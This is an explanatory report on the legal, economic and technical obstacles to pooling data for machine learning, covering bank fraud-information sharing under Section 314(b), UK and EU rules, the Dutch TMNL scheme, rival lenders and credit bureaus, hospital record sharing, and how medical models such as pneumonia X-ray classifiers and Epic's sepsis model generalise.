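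Financial regulators want to be able to inspect data without asking a foreign court, and this can be achieved without requiring firms to store the data locally. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits local storage requirements for financial firms as long as regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data.

### Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about people, organisations and countries that they suspect of involvement in terrorism or money laundering. It covers institutions that US law requires to have an anti-money-laundering programme, and associations of such institutions.

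The main attraction of Section 314(b) is its safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions from liability. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), the safe harbour covers both sharing the information and failing to tell the person concerned. A US bank that meets the conditions is therefore protected from a claim like Tournier's.

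The conditions for the 314(b) safe harbour are mostly administrative. According to America's Credit Unions' *"Fraud" and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*, an institution must register with FinCEN, name a contact, check that the other institution has registered, and have procedures to keep the information it receives secure and confidential. The safe harbour does not cover suspicious activity reports themselves, although institutions preparing a joint report may discuss it with one another.

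Foreign banks are largely outside the scheme. A US bank can use the safe harbour to share data with a foreign bank only if the foreign bank meets the US definition of a financial institution and is required to have a US AML programme. FinCEN (2025) issued separate guidance on cross-border sharing that the safe harbour does not protect.

### What FinCEN clarified in June 2026

Section 314(b) refers to terrorism and money laundering, but the first payment in the chain was a fraud. McDermott reports that banks had long hesitated to share fraud information because they were unsure what the programme covered.

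On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced its Section 314(b) guidance on information sharing, and the U.S. Treasury announced that banks may share information about suspected fraud. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains the legal reasoning. Money laundering involves the proceeds of crimes on a statutory list that includes bank fraud and wire fraud, so a bank that suspects fraud also suspects an activity that may involve laundering. The bank does not have to identify the particular proceeds.

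The guidance also confirms that banks may share information in real time and in any format. Treasury's examples include surveillance footage, IP addresses, new payees followed by large transfers, and logins from places far apart. The bank receiving the information does not need to have any known connection to the suspect. If the three banks were American and registered, Bank B could alert Bank C at 10:06, while the money was still there. With only five minutes before the money was spent, the banks would almost certainly need an automated system.

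The guidance mostly changed emphasis. Morrison Foerster notes that it changed no law or rule, and FinCEN had already told banks in its *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) that they need not tie their suspicion to specific proceeds. Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reports that by FinCEN's count, less than half of the information banks share under the 314(b) programme relates to money laundering or terrorist financing, and most of it concerns fraud.

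Bank supervisors endorsed the guidance on 9 July. The OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026) encourages banks to share information about suspected fraud, and repeats that they may do so even if they have no reason to think the information concerns the recipient's existing customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, encouraged institutions to join the programme. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary, but McDermott wonders whether examiners will still come to expect participation.

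*Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to put the protection for fraud information into law. Without such a law, a bank that relied on the guidance could still lose a lawsuit, because no court has tested whether the safe harbour covers fraud, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. FinCEN can also rewrite its guidance at any time.

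Customers have a reason to be wary of a broader safe harbour. If Bank B wrongly describes someone as a money mule, several banks may refuse that person an account. They may never learn why, and would find it hard to hold Bank B liable.

### Britain's 2023 provisions

The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets banks and some other regulated businesses share customer information to prevent or detect economic crime without breaching their duty of confidence. A bank may share information in response to another bank's request. It may also send a warning if it has restricted or closed a customer's account because of concerns about economic crime, or would have done so had the customer stayed. Some businesses can also share warnings through an intermediary, such as a common database. The Act protects businesses that share information in these ways from most civil claims by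 the customer, but they must still comply with data protection law.

### Information-sharing partnerships under EU law

From 10 July 2027, Article 75 of the EU regulation will allow banks, other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties and public authorities to join "partnerships for information sharing". Members may exchange customers' identities, transactions, sources of wealth and risk assessments where strictly necessary for checking customers or detecting and reporting suspicious activity.

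Banks may share this information about a customer only if the customer presents a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, falls into one of several categories that call for extra checks, or poses a risk the bank cannot judge without more information. The last condition could cover few customers or very many, depending on how regulators interpret it.

Before a partnership starts, its members must assess the risks to personal data, and their supervisors must verify the safeguards. Members must record every exchange. They may share information about a suspicion report only if the financial intelligence unit that received the report agrees. Any AI system that produced the information must have had adequate human oversight.

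Article 75 is also meant to prevent one bank's mistake from spreading. A bank must make its own assessment of another member's information before closing an account because of it. If the bank uses the information in deciding to end the relationship, it must record the source.

Unlike section 314(b), Article 75 contains no general safe harbour, and members remain responsible for complying with EU and national law. A cautious bank will want to know what "strictly necessary" means. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, is writing guidelines with the European Data Protection Board, but they do not plan to consult on a draft until the first half of 2027 (AMLA, 2026). Banks may therefore have to design the first partnerships without final guidelines.

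### The rise and fall of Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Dutch banks had already tried something much broader. In July 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for suspicious patterns that no single bank could see. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light*.

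*Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reported that TMNL would begin with corporate customers and use AI to search the payments between the banks. It worked on pseudonymised data and sent alerts back to the banks, which investigated their own customers. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) notes that TMNL's founders were counting on an amendment to Dutch law that would enable collective monitoring.

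The resulting bill would have let banks pool all customers' transactions except private individuals' payments under €100, as the Dutch government's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket* sets out. The pool would have included most people's salaries and rent.

In its formal opinion on the draft bill, the Dutch data protection authority found no reasonable balance between the bill's aim and its intrusion on privacy, and advised the government not to proceed unless it resolved the objection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). In October 2022 the authority warned of "unprecedented mass surveillance" and called the plan a "banking dragnet" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’*, 2022).

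The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later cited judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, including *Digital Rights Ireland*. In that 2014 case, the Court struck down a directive that made telephone companies keep records of everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. The same criticism applied to a pool of nearly all Dutch bank payments.

The Raad van State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, concluded that the government had not shown joint monitoring to be necessary or proportionate. It also objected that the bill left banks to devise the protections for citizens and businesses, and it recommended removing joint monitoring from the bill. The first criticism was partly a demand for evidence. The best evidence would come from a full pool, which the banks could not create without the law, but they could have measured what joint monitoring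 added for corporate customers and published the results.

An early version of the new EU regulation would have let each country decide whether to allow this kind of sharing. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the European Commission feared financial firms would move to whichever country interpreted the power most broadly. Only the Netherlands expressly wanted to keep the national option, and negotiators dropped it from the final deal.

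The common EU rule that replaced the Dutch bill is broader in some respects, since it covers many kinds of business across the EU. But it limits which customers' data members may share, which ruled out TMNL's approach. In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that the scheme did not comply (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). That July the banks decided to wind it down and explore a model that would fit the new law (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

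### A warning is not a training set

TMNL's failure shows why letting banks share warnings usually doesn't help much with machine learning. Sharing laws generally require a bank to have some reason to look at a particular customer. But training a model also requires the records of ordinary customers, because the model must learn how suspicious behaviour differs from normal behaviour.

| Law | What a bank may share | Can banks pool everyone's payments for training? |
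|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Data on customers who have not opted out, and on any customer to prevent fraud | Possibly, for fraud prevention or with records that identify nobody |
| Section 314(b) | Information about suspected laundering, terrorism or fraud | Not under the safe harbour, which depends on suspicion |
| UK Act of 2023 | Answers to requests, and warnings after action against a customer | No |
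| EU Article 75 | Listed information on higher-risk and unclear customers | No, unless regulators read "unclear" very broadly |
| Dutch bill (joint monitoring never enacted) | All transactions except private ones under €100 | It would have allowed the pool, but for AML purposes only |

Suppose a group of banks has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to criminals. The banks rate 5,000 accounts as higher-risk, 400 of which belong to criminals. If the banks pool only those accounts, 8% of the pool belongs to criminals, compared with 1% of all accounts. Even a perfect model would find at most 40% of the criminals if it searched only the pool. If the banks used a model trained on the pool to search the other 95,000 accounts, the distribution shift would be severe, because only about one in 158 of those accounts belongs to a criminal and their owners behave differently from the customers in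 the pool. Joint monitoring could also help most with finding the 600 criminals outside the pool, since no bank had noticed them on its own.

Banks can still use shared warnings to improve their models. Morrison Foerster notes that a US bank may feed information it receives under section 314(b) into its own transaction monitoring. A bank could, for instance, label its own accounts using other banks' warnings and retrain its model on them. The labels would be better, but the training data would still cover only one bank's payments.

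Article 76 of the EU regulation lets a bank base automated decisions on AI only if the system's data come from the bank's checks on its customers. The regulation covers these checks and data-sharing partnerships in separate chapters, so it is unclear whether such a system could use a partner's data. The article also forbids commercial use of data processed under the regulation, so banks could not reuse data pooled to fight money laundering to train a model that sets loan prices.

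US banks have more freedom to share data, but removing the identifiers from payments would particularly damage a model that detects money laundering. The model has to link the £2,000 an account receives at Bank B to the £1,900 the same account sends to Bank C six minutes later. If the banks replace each account number with a consistent code, the model can still trace the money, but the pattern of payments may reveal who owns the account.

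Some companies can train on many banks' data because of their place in the payment system. Visa and Mastercard process card payments for thousands of banks and use the transaction data to build fraud models. Early Warning Services, a company owned by seven large US banks, collects account and fraud data from many institutions and sells risk checks back to them.

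## Why do organisations withhold data that they could lawfully share?

Visa and Mastercard can train models on thousands of banks' payments because the banks have to send them those payments anyway. Most organisations would have to choose to share their data, and many don't, even where the law allows it. One possible reason is that they compete with each other.

### Two lenders and their good customers

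Suppose Lender A has records of 90,000 borrowers and Lender B has records of 10,000, and each uses its records to predict who will repay. The part of the prediction error that comes from chance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so pooling would cut this part of the error by about 5% for A (1 − √0.9) and about 68% for B (1 − √0.1). If each 1% cut saves a lender 10p a year per borrower, pooling would save A about £46,000 a year and B about £68,000.

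Pooling would also show each lender who the other's most reliable borrowers are, so that it could offer them cheaper loans. Suppose each lender loses 1% of its customers this way, and a customer is worth £100 a year. Lender A, with 90,000 customers, would lose £90,000 a year to B, while B, with 10,000 customers, would lose £10,000 a year to A.

Suppose lender A would gain £56,000 a year from lender B's records but lose £90,000 a year by revealing its own, while B would gain £158,000 and lose £10,000. A lender shares only if it expects to gain more than it loses, so A refuses, although sharing would leave the two together £114,000 a year better off. The lender with more data gains less, because extra records add little to what it already knows, and risks more, because it has more customers to lose. B could pay A £50,000 a year to take part and both would still benefit, but A would first have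 to trust an estimate of how many customers it would lose.

Two lenders of equal size would both gain from pooling their records, but each would gain more if it could use the other's records and withhold its own. If each has 50,000 borrowers, pooling saves each lender about £146,000. Each also loses £50,000 of business but wins the same amount.

| Gain or loss per year | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
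| **A shares** | A +£146,000, B +£146,000 | A −£50,000, B +£196,000 |
| **A withholds** | A +£196,000, B −£50,000 | No change |

A is £50,000 better off withholding its data whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Unless access depends on contributing, both will try to free ride by taking without giving, so neither will share.

### A contract for rivals

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, looked for a contract that rivals would accept. In their model, firm *i* ends up with *N*ᵢ records, and *P*(*N*ᵢ) is the chance that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. This chance rises with the number of records. The firm's share of customers is

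*m*ᵢ = *P*(*N*ᵢ)ʳ / (Σⱼ *P*(*N*ⱼ)ʳ + *P*₀)

Here *r* measures how strongly customers respond to quality, and *P*₀ measures how strongly firms outside the arrangement attract customers. Profit is *m*ᵢ × *P*(*N*ᵢ). When a rival gets more data, the denominator grows and the firm's own share falls.

They proved that as long as no firm has everyone's records, some exchange would leave every firm better off. Under the contract they propose, a trusted intermediary collects copies of all the records and gives each firm just enough to raise everyone's *P* by the same proportion. The firm that started with the most data receives all the records, and smaller firms receive fewer. The partners' market shares stay the same relative to one another, so no firm loses customers to a partner. If extra data bring diminishing returns, a firm cannot profit by hiding some of its records.

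Under the contract, Lender A would share very little of its data with Lender B. Suppose *P*(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + 10,000), *r* is 1 and there are no other lenders. *P* is then 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. If they pooled everything, both would reach 0.91 and split the market equally, so A's profit would fall by 21% and B's would rise by 155%. Under the contract, A receives all 10,000 of B's records, B receives 204 of A's 90,000, and both profits rise by 1%. A has no reason to refuse, but only because it gives B so little. If the two lenders had 50,000 records each, the contract would give each of them all of the other's records, and both profits would rise by 9%.

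Colin-Mourre and colleagues also tried the contract on 20,000 real hotel bookings from Expedia, which they divided among two to ten invented firms. Each firm's model had to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from. Calculated profits rose least, by 8%, for two very unequal firms with an easy task, and most, by 68%, for several similar firms with the hardest task. Returns to data did not diminish smoothly here, but a firm could still gain at most 0.04% by hiding records, or 1.4% if two firms did so at once. These profits come from the formula, and no company has signed such a contract.

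The model also assumes that firms' records differ only in number, but lenders' records differ in whom they cover. B may have records of farmers or recent immigrants whom A has never served, which would make B's records worth more to A than the formula implies. The model further assumes that firms compete on quality with prices fixed, but lenders also compete on interest rates. To work out who should receive what, someone must first train many models on different amounts of data.

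### Credit bureaus and reciprocity

Lenders have long used a simpler solution, the credit bureau, which collects repayment records from rival lenders and sells them reports on loan applicants. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) describes reciprocity as the governing rule. A lender gets access only if it supplies its own data accurately and on time, and it can be fined or expelled if it doesn't. This rules out the two outcomes in which one lender shares and the other doesn't. Of the 49 countries in the paper's survey, fewer than 20% had a private bureau before 1950, and more than 60% had one by about 2000.

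A shared repayment record also changes how borrowers behave. Someone who knows that every lender will see a default has more reason to repay, and cannot borrow from five lenders at once without their finding out. Sharing can also enlarge the market, whereas in the payoff example customers only moved between firms. The research group PERC (2014) urged lenders who opposed fuller credit reporting on business grounds to reconsider, partly on the grounds that it could help them lend more to new clients.

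Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, predicted that lenders would share more data where borrowers move often, and less where lenders fear new competitors. When borrowers move often, a lender gets many applicants whom only a distant rival knows. Private credit reporting is indeed comparatively extensive in countries where people often move home, such as the United States and Australia.

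The best evidence on individual lenders comes from PayNet, a US credit bureau for business equipment loans that opened in 2001. Before then, lenders phoned or faxed competitors to ask about an applicant. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016) describes how PayNet required members to share all past, present and future credit files, kept lenders' identities anonymous, and expelled those who falsified data. PayNet used all the pooled files to estimate its own credit scores, so rival lenders were using a model built on shared data long before the term "federated learning" was in use.

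Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, followed 218 lenders that joined a credit bureau between 2001 and 2014. Lenders joined earlier if borrowers in their existing markets already switched lenders often, so they had less to lose by sharing. They also joined earlier if outsiders found it hard to judge borrowers in the markets they wanted to enter, so they had more to gain. As membership grew, lenders outside the bureau lost borrowers and market share, which gave them a reason to join. A large lender that would refuse to share data with a single rival may therefore join a bureau once enough of its rivals have.

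Loans made after a lender joined defaulted less often, and the average borrower's total credit rose by 7.3% around the time lenders first shared that borrower's file. The later paper found that only borrowers with good payment records gained, while lenders moved credit away from those with poor ones. Lenders chose when to join, so other changes in their business may explain part of the fall in defaults.

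*More Data, More Credit?* (Ongena, Briglevics and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by studying a nationwide rule that made lenders disclose borrowers' total debts. Banks accepted more applications and lent more, and defaults fell. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 1999) compared countries and found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders share information, though those countries also differ in other ways.

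Reciprocity can also keep newcomers out. In Britain, the four largest banks were once the main banks for more than 80% of small firms. HM Treasury's *The Small and Medium Sized Business (Credit Information) Regulations 2015* (2024) reports that a new lender offering loans but no current accounts had no current-account data to trade, so it saw only warning flags while established banks saw the underlying figures. Coverage of consumers is also uneven. The FCA (2026), Britain's financial regulator, found that lenders in newer parts of the market sometimes report to only one or two of the three main bureaus.

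### The column that card lenders stopped sharing

US consumer credit bureaus do not require reciprocity, and one part of their system has broken down. In 2013 the bureaus began selling a product that combined cardholders' balances with the amounts they paid each month. Before that, two people who each owed $2,000 looked the same to an outside lender. The new product let a lender tell who spent heavily and paid in full every month, and who carried debt and paid interest. Both kinds of customer can be profitable, and a rival could now find them and send them offers.

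Card lenders responded by withholding the payment amounts. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) reports that the proportion of card accounts with payment amounts fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. None of the six largest card lenders now shares them. Customers of the lenders that stopped sharing spent 31% more on average than customers of the lenders that continued. Lenders had reason to see the product as a threat, because cardholders whose payments it had exposed opened more new cards.

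This is unusually clear evidence that lenders withheld the data because of rivalry. Privacy law did not single out that column, and the lenders kept sending the bureaus other data about the same accounts, so the cost of building a connection cannot explain the change. Over the same period, lenders shared more payment information on car loans and mortgages. The researchers found that this information does little to predict profit on car loans and unsecured loans. TransUnion, the bureau that supplied the data, had the right to review the paper before release.

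### Hospitals and their software suppliers

Sharing records makes it easier for patients to change hospitals and for hospitals to change software suppliers. Hospitals and suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to make sharing difficult, a practice that US law now forbids as "information blocking".

The main evidence comes from federal surveys of health information exchanges, organisations that pass records between providers. Healthcare Dive reported in July 2026 that 71% of exchanges had experienced possible information blocking in 2025, down from more than 90% in 2019. About 60% said software developers at least sometimes used fees to obstruct sharing, and about a third said both developers and health systems sometimes refused outright to share. Blocking seems to be concentrated in fewer organisations, but those that do it routinely are no less common than before.

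These figures measure what exchanges believe. *Trends in State, Local, and Regional Health Information Organizations’ Experiences*, from ONC, the federal health technology office, cautions that whether a practice counts as blocking depends on the facts of each case. A fee that looks obstructive to an exchange may cover a real cost. Hospitals also report much less blocking. In another ONC survey, 12% perceived possible blocking by software developers in 2023.

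Differences in data sharing between areas fit a commercial motive. *The relationship between hospital and ehr vendor market dynamics* links competition between hospitals to fewer health information exchanges in an area, and competition between software suppliers to lower participation by hospitals. According to EHRIntelligence, exchanges also report more information blocking in areas where suppliers compete harder, though other features of those markets could be responsible. Standard terms can make it easier for rivals to share. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, makes every provider in its exchange network accept the same rules, which spares rivals from negotiating separate deals, according to *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems*.

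All this concerns records sent for treatment, usually one patient at a time. A hospital that copied its whole archive into a training pool would reveal far more about its business, so commercial concerns would probably make it more reluctant to share.

Two lawsuits show how hard it can be to tell whether a company is withholding data to protect patients or its own business. Particle Health, which retrieves medical records for clients, sued Epic in 2024, alleging that Epic cut off some clients to protect its own product for insurers. Epic said it was protecting patients' privacy, because clients had obtained records for purposes other than treatment. In September 2025 a federal judge let some of the competition claims proceed. In January 2026 Epic and several health systems sued another data company, Health Gorilla, alleging that it had let firms obtain the records of nearly 300,000 patients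 by falsely claiming to treat them. Health Gorilla denied wrongdoing.

### How competition law cuts both ways

Competition law can discourage sharing because a pool may show rivals one another's prices. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a group of Portuguese banks that had exchanged their planned loan margins and recent lending volumes, and held that such an exchange can be unlawful even without proof that it affected prices. US competition authorities once promised not to challenge certain exchanges of old, aggregated price data between hospitals, but they withdrew the promise in 2023. The risk is small for the five hospitals in the earlier example, because head scans contain no prices, but much greater for lenders that want to pool loan records that include interest rates.

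In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the same court held that a Spanish credit register did not in principle restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal who had made each loan, and all lenders could use it on equal terms. A theoretical model described in Jappelli and Pagano's survey gives a reason for caution about such registers. In the model, lenders compete hard for new customers because they expect to profit later from what they alone know about them. Once lenders share that knowledge, they have less reason to offer a good rate at the start.

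Refusing to share can also break the law. Under the EU Court's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may have to give a rival access if the rival cannot do without it, a refusal would eliminate competition, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. This test is hard to meet, because a rival can often collect or buy some data elsewhere. US courts are generally reluctant to make a company help its competitors.

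A jointly run pool is more exposed to pressure to admit competitors. Insurance Ireland, a trade association, runs a database of claims that insurers use to detect fraud. The European Commission suspected the association of delaying or denying competing insurers access to the database, and in 2022 the association promised fair and open conditions for joining. Founders therefore cannot count on keeping the benefits of a successful pool to themselves, which reduces their incentive to pay for building it.

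### Companies that already have the data

A company that supplies competing organisations can avoid much of this rivalry. Hospitals that use Epic's software can send it records without setting up a new connection or giving the records to a competing hospital. Epic's Cosmos collection holds records from these hospitals for more than 300 million patients, without direct identifiers. Contributors can use the collection for research, so Cosmos is also based on reciprocity.

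*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained on Cosmos records from 118 million patients, covering 115 billion medical events such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The models predict the next events in a patient's record. On 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models built for each task, and larger models trained on more data did better. The tests used real patients' records, but these also came from Cosmos, so the tests did not validate the models at hospitals with different software.

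Payment companies have done the same. In May 2025 Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Thieves often test stolen card numbers by making small payments, and Stripe said the model raised its detection of such attacks on large businesses from 59% to 97%. The improvement is hard to judge because Stripe did not publish the rate of false alarms. That November, Visa researchers described TransactionGPT, which was trained on card transactions and outperformed a model the company already used. In 2026 Mastercard announced a model trained on billions of card transactions.

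These companies are in a more extreme version of Lender A's position. Another hospital's records would add little to Cosmos, but a competitor could greatly improve its product with a copy of Cosmos. Hospitals and merchants may get better predictions as customers, but the company decides who can use the model and at what price.

### What practitioners say stops them

Organisations without such a collection have to find partners. Between May and September 2025, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated learning. This approach avoids some of the legal problems of pooling data, which makes the other obstacles easier to see.

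All the interviewees described projects under legal contracts, which covered matters such as how partners would train the model, who could use it and the penalties for a breach. Partners relied more on these contracts and on a coordinator they trusted than on the cryptography that researchers have developed for parties who do not trust each other. Each partner's legal team had to approve, so any one team could delay all the partners. An interviewee from finance said that outside partners wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to one another.

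Unequal contributions caused the trouble that the payoff example predicts. Partners with the least or worst data tended to gain the most, which the others thought unfair. Projects therefore formed mainly between organisations of similar size, which contributed about the same amount and received the same model. Researchers have designed many formulas for measuring and rewarding contributions, but the organisations rarely considered them, so they may not adopt an elaborate sharing contract either.

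Other obstacles were more basic. One interviewee said that many companies still kept their data in Excel sheets. Another described a field called "address" in one organisation and "location" in another. Matching such fields can require official approval because it means showing outsiders how the data are organised. On one fraud project, the company would not even tell the researchers its fraud rate, so they used typical industry figures. A researcher on the project thought it failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did.

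Agreeing on what fields mean is also harder than matching their names. One bank may count a payment as fraud if a criminal tricked the customer into making it, while another counts only payments the customer did not authorise. A model trained on their pooled records would get contradictory labels for the same kind of event. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) reports that X9, a US standards body, has set up a forum on this problem because the payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what the data mean.

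Kuo and colleagues found that the 200 most-cited papers on federated learning between organisations concentrated on technical problems. They also interviewed 21 people, but only four worked for organisations that held data. Ten worked for companies that supply the software or run the projects, and the rest were researchers. A bank that refused at the outset, for fear of its rivals or on its lawyers' advice, would not have appeared in the study. The interviews therefore probably understate how much rivalry and legal concerns prevent sharing, but they show that cost and poor preparation can stop a project even after the partners have agreed to try.

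The effort and expense of sharing data do not always deter organisations. Lenders took about six months on average to join PayNet, depending mostly on how compatible their computer systems were with the bureau's, and hundreds thought it worthwhile. Membership gave them information they could use on the next loan application. By contrast, only about a third of health information exchanges cover their running costs from participants' fees alone, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*.

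For a new pool, cost and lack of readiness are likely to matter first, because they can end a project before anyone estimates how many customers an organisation might lose by sharing. Rivalry matters more once the connections exist. The card lenders had the systems, the legal permission and years of practice, but they still withheld the one column that would have shown competitors which customers to pursue.

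## What does isolation cost medical models?

A hospital that trains a model only on its own records may have too few examples. Those examples may also lack variety because they come from one local population, one set of scanners and one group of doctors. More records from the same hospital can solve the first problem but not the second, so it helps to measure their effects separately.

### How error falls as cases are added

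A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of cases in its training data. It often fits this formula fairly well:

error(*n*) = *a* · *n*⁻ᵇ + *c*

Here *n* is the number of cases, *a* sets how much error learning can remove, and *b* sets how quickly that error falls as *n* grows. The floor, *c*, is the error that remains however many cases there are, perhaps because the scan does not contain the answer or because doctors disagree about it. Researchers estimate the curve by training the same model on larger and larger portions of their data.

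Suppose *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.05. A hospital with 1,000 cases would have an error of about 15%. If twenty such hospitals pooled their cases, the error would fall to about 9%. Another twentyfold increase, to 400,000 cases, would lower it only to 6.7%. Halving the part of the error above the floor *c* takes about ten times as many cases, so small hospitals gain far more from pooling than large ones do.

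Even large hospitals can run short of training examples. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* points out that doctors now divide common cancers, such as lung cancer, by their genetic profile, which turns each into a collection of rarer diseases. A hospital with 1,000 lung cancer patients may have only 20 with a particular mutation.

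### Why more patients from the same hospital may not help

The formula assumes that the model is used on patients like those in its training data. At another hospital, distribution shift adds an error, *d*. If *d* is 0.06, the model trained on 1,000 cases has an error of 21% at the other hospital, and a model trained on 20,000 cases from the first hospital has an error of 15%. Even with unlimited cases from the first hospital, the error at the other hospital would never fall below 11%.

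The same limit applies to a simple average. Suppose the share of coughing patients who have pneumonia varies between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A hospital with data on a million patients could measure its own share almost exactly, but that share would still typically be about 5 points away from the average across all hospitals. The average of twenty hospitals' shares would typically be only about 1.1 points away (5 / √20).

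A model can also score well without detecting the disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the model can learn to recognise pictures from that machine instead. More X-rays from the same hospital would contain the same pattern, so training on them would not discourage the shortcut.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

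Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives the AUC of each model at each site.

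| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each model trained at a single site did clearly worse on X-rays from the other training site than on X-rays from its own. The results for Indiana are much less certain, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

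On a test set that mixed images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the pooled model's AUC rose to 0.931, but at each site separately the model was no better than the site's own. The mixed score was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test.

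Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

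The researchers then built five artificial pools, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the models trained on the four unbalanced pools all scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced pool.

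Pooling is therefore safer if its builders balance the rate of disease across hospitals and test the model at each hospital separately. Even then, the model can learn shortcuts that exist at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that recognises the tube could pass tests at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and does not yet have one.

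### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic released a model to predict it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is unlikely to have lacked examples, since Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

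*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

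Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis as recorded in billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called that definition imprecise and said it was not the one that mattered to patients. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic replied that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the model to their own patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could partly predict sepsis by detecting that a doctor already suspected it.

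*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

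Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, trained locally and using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

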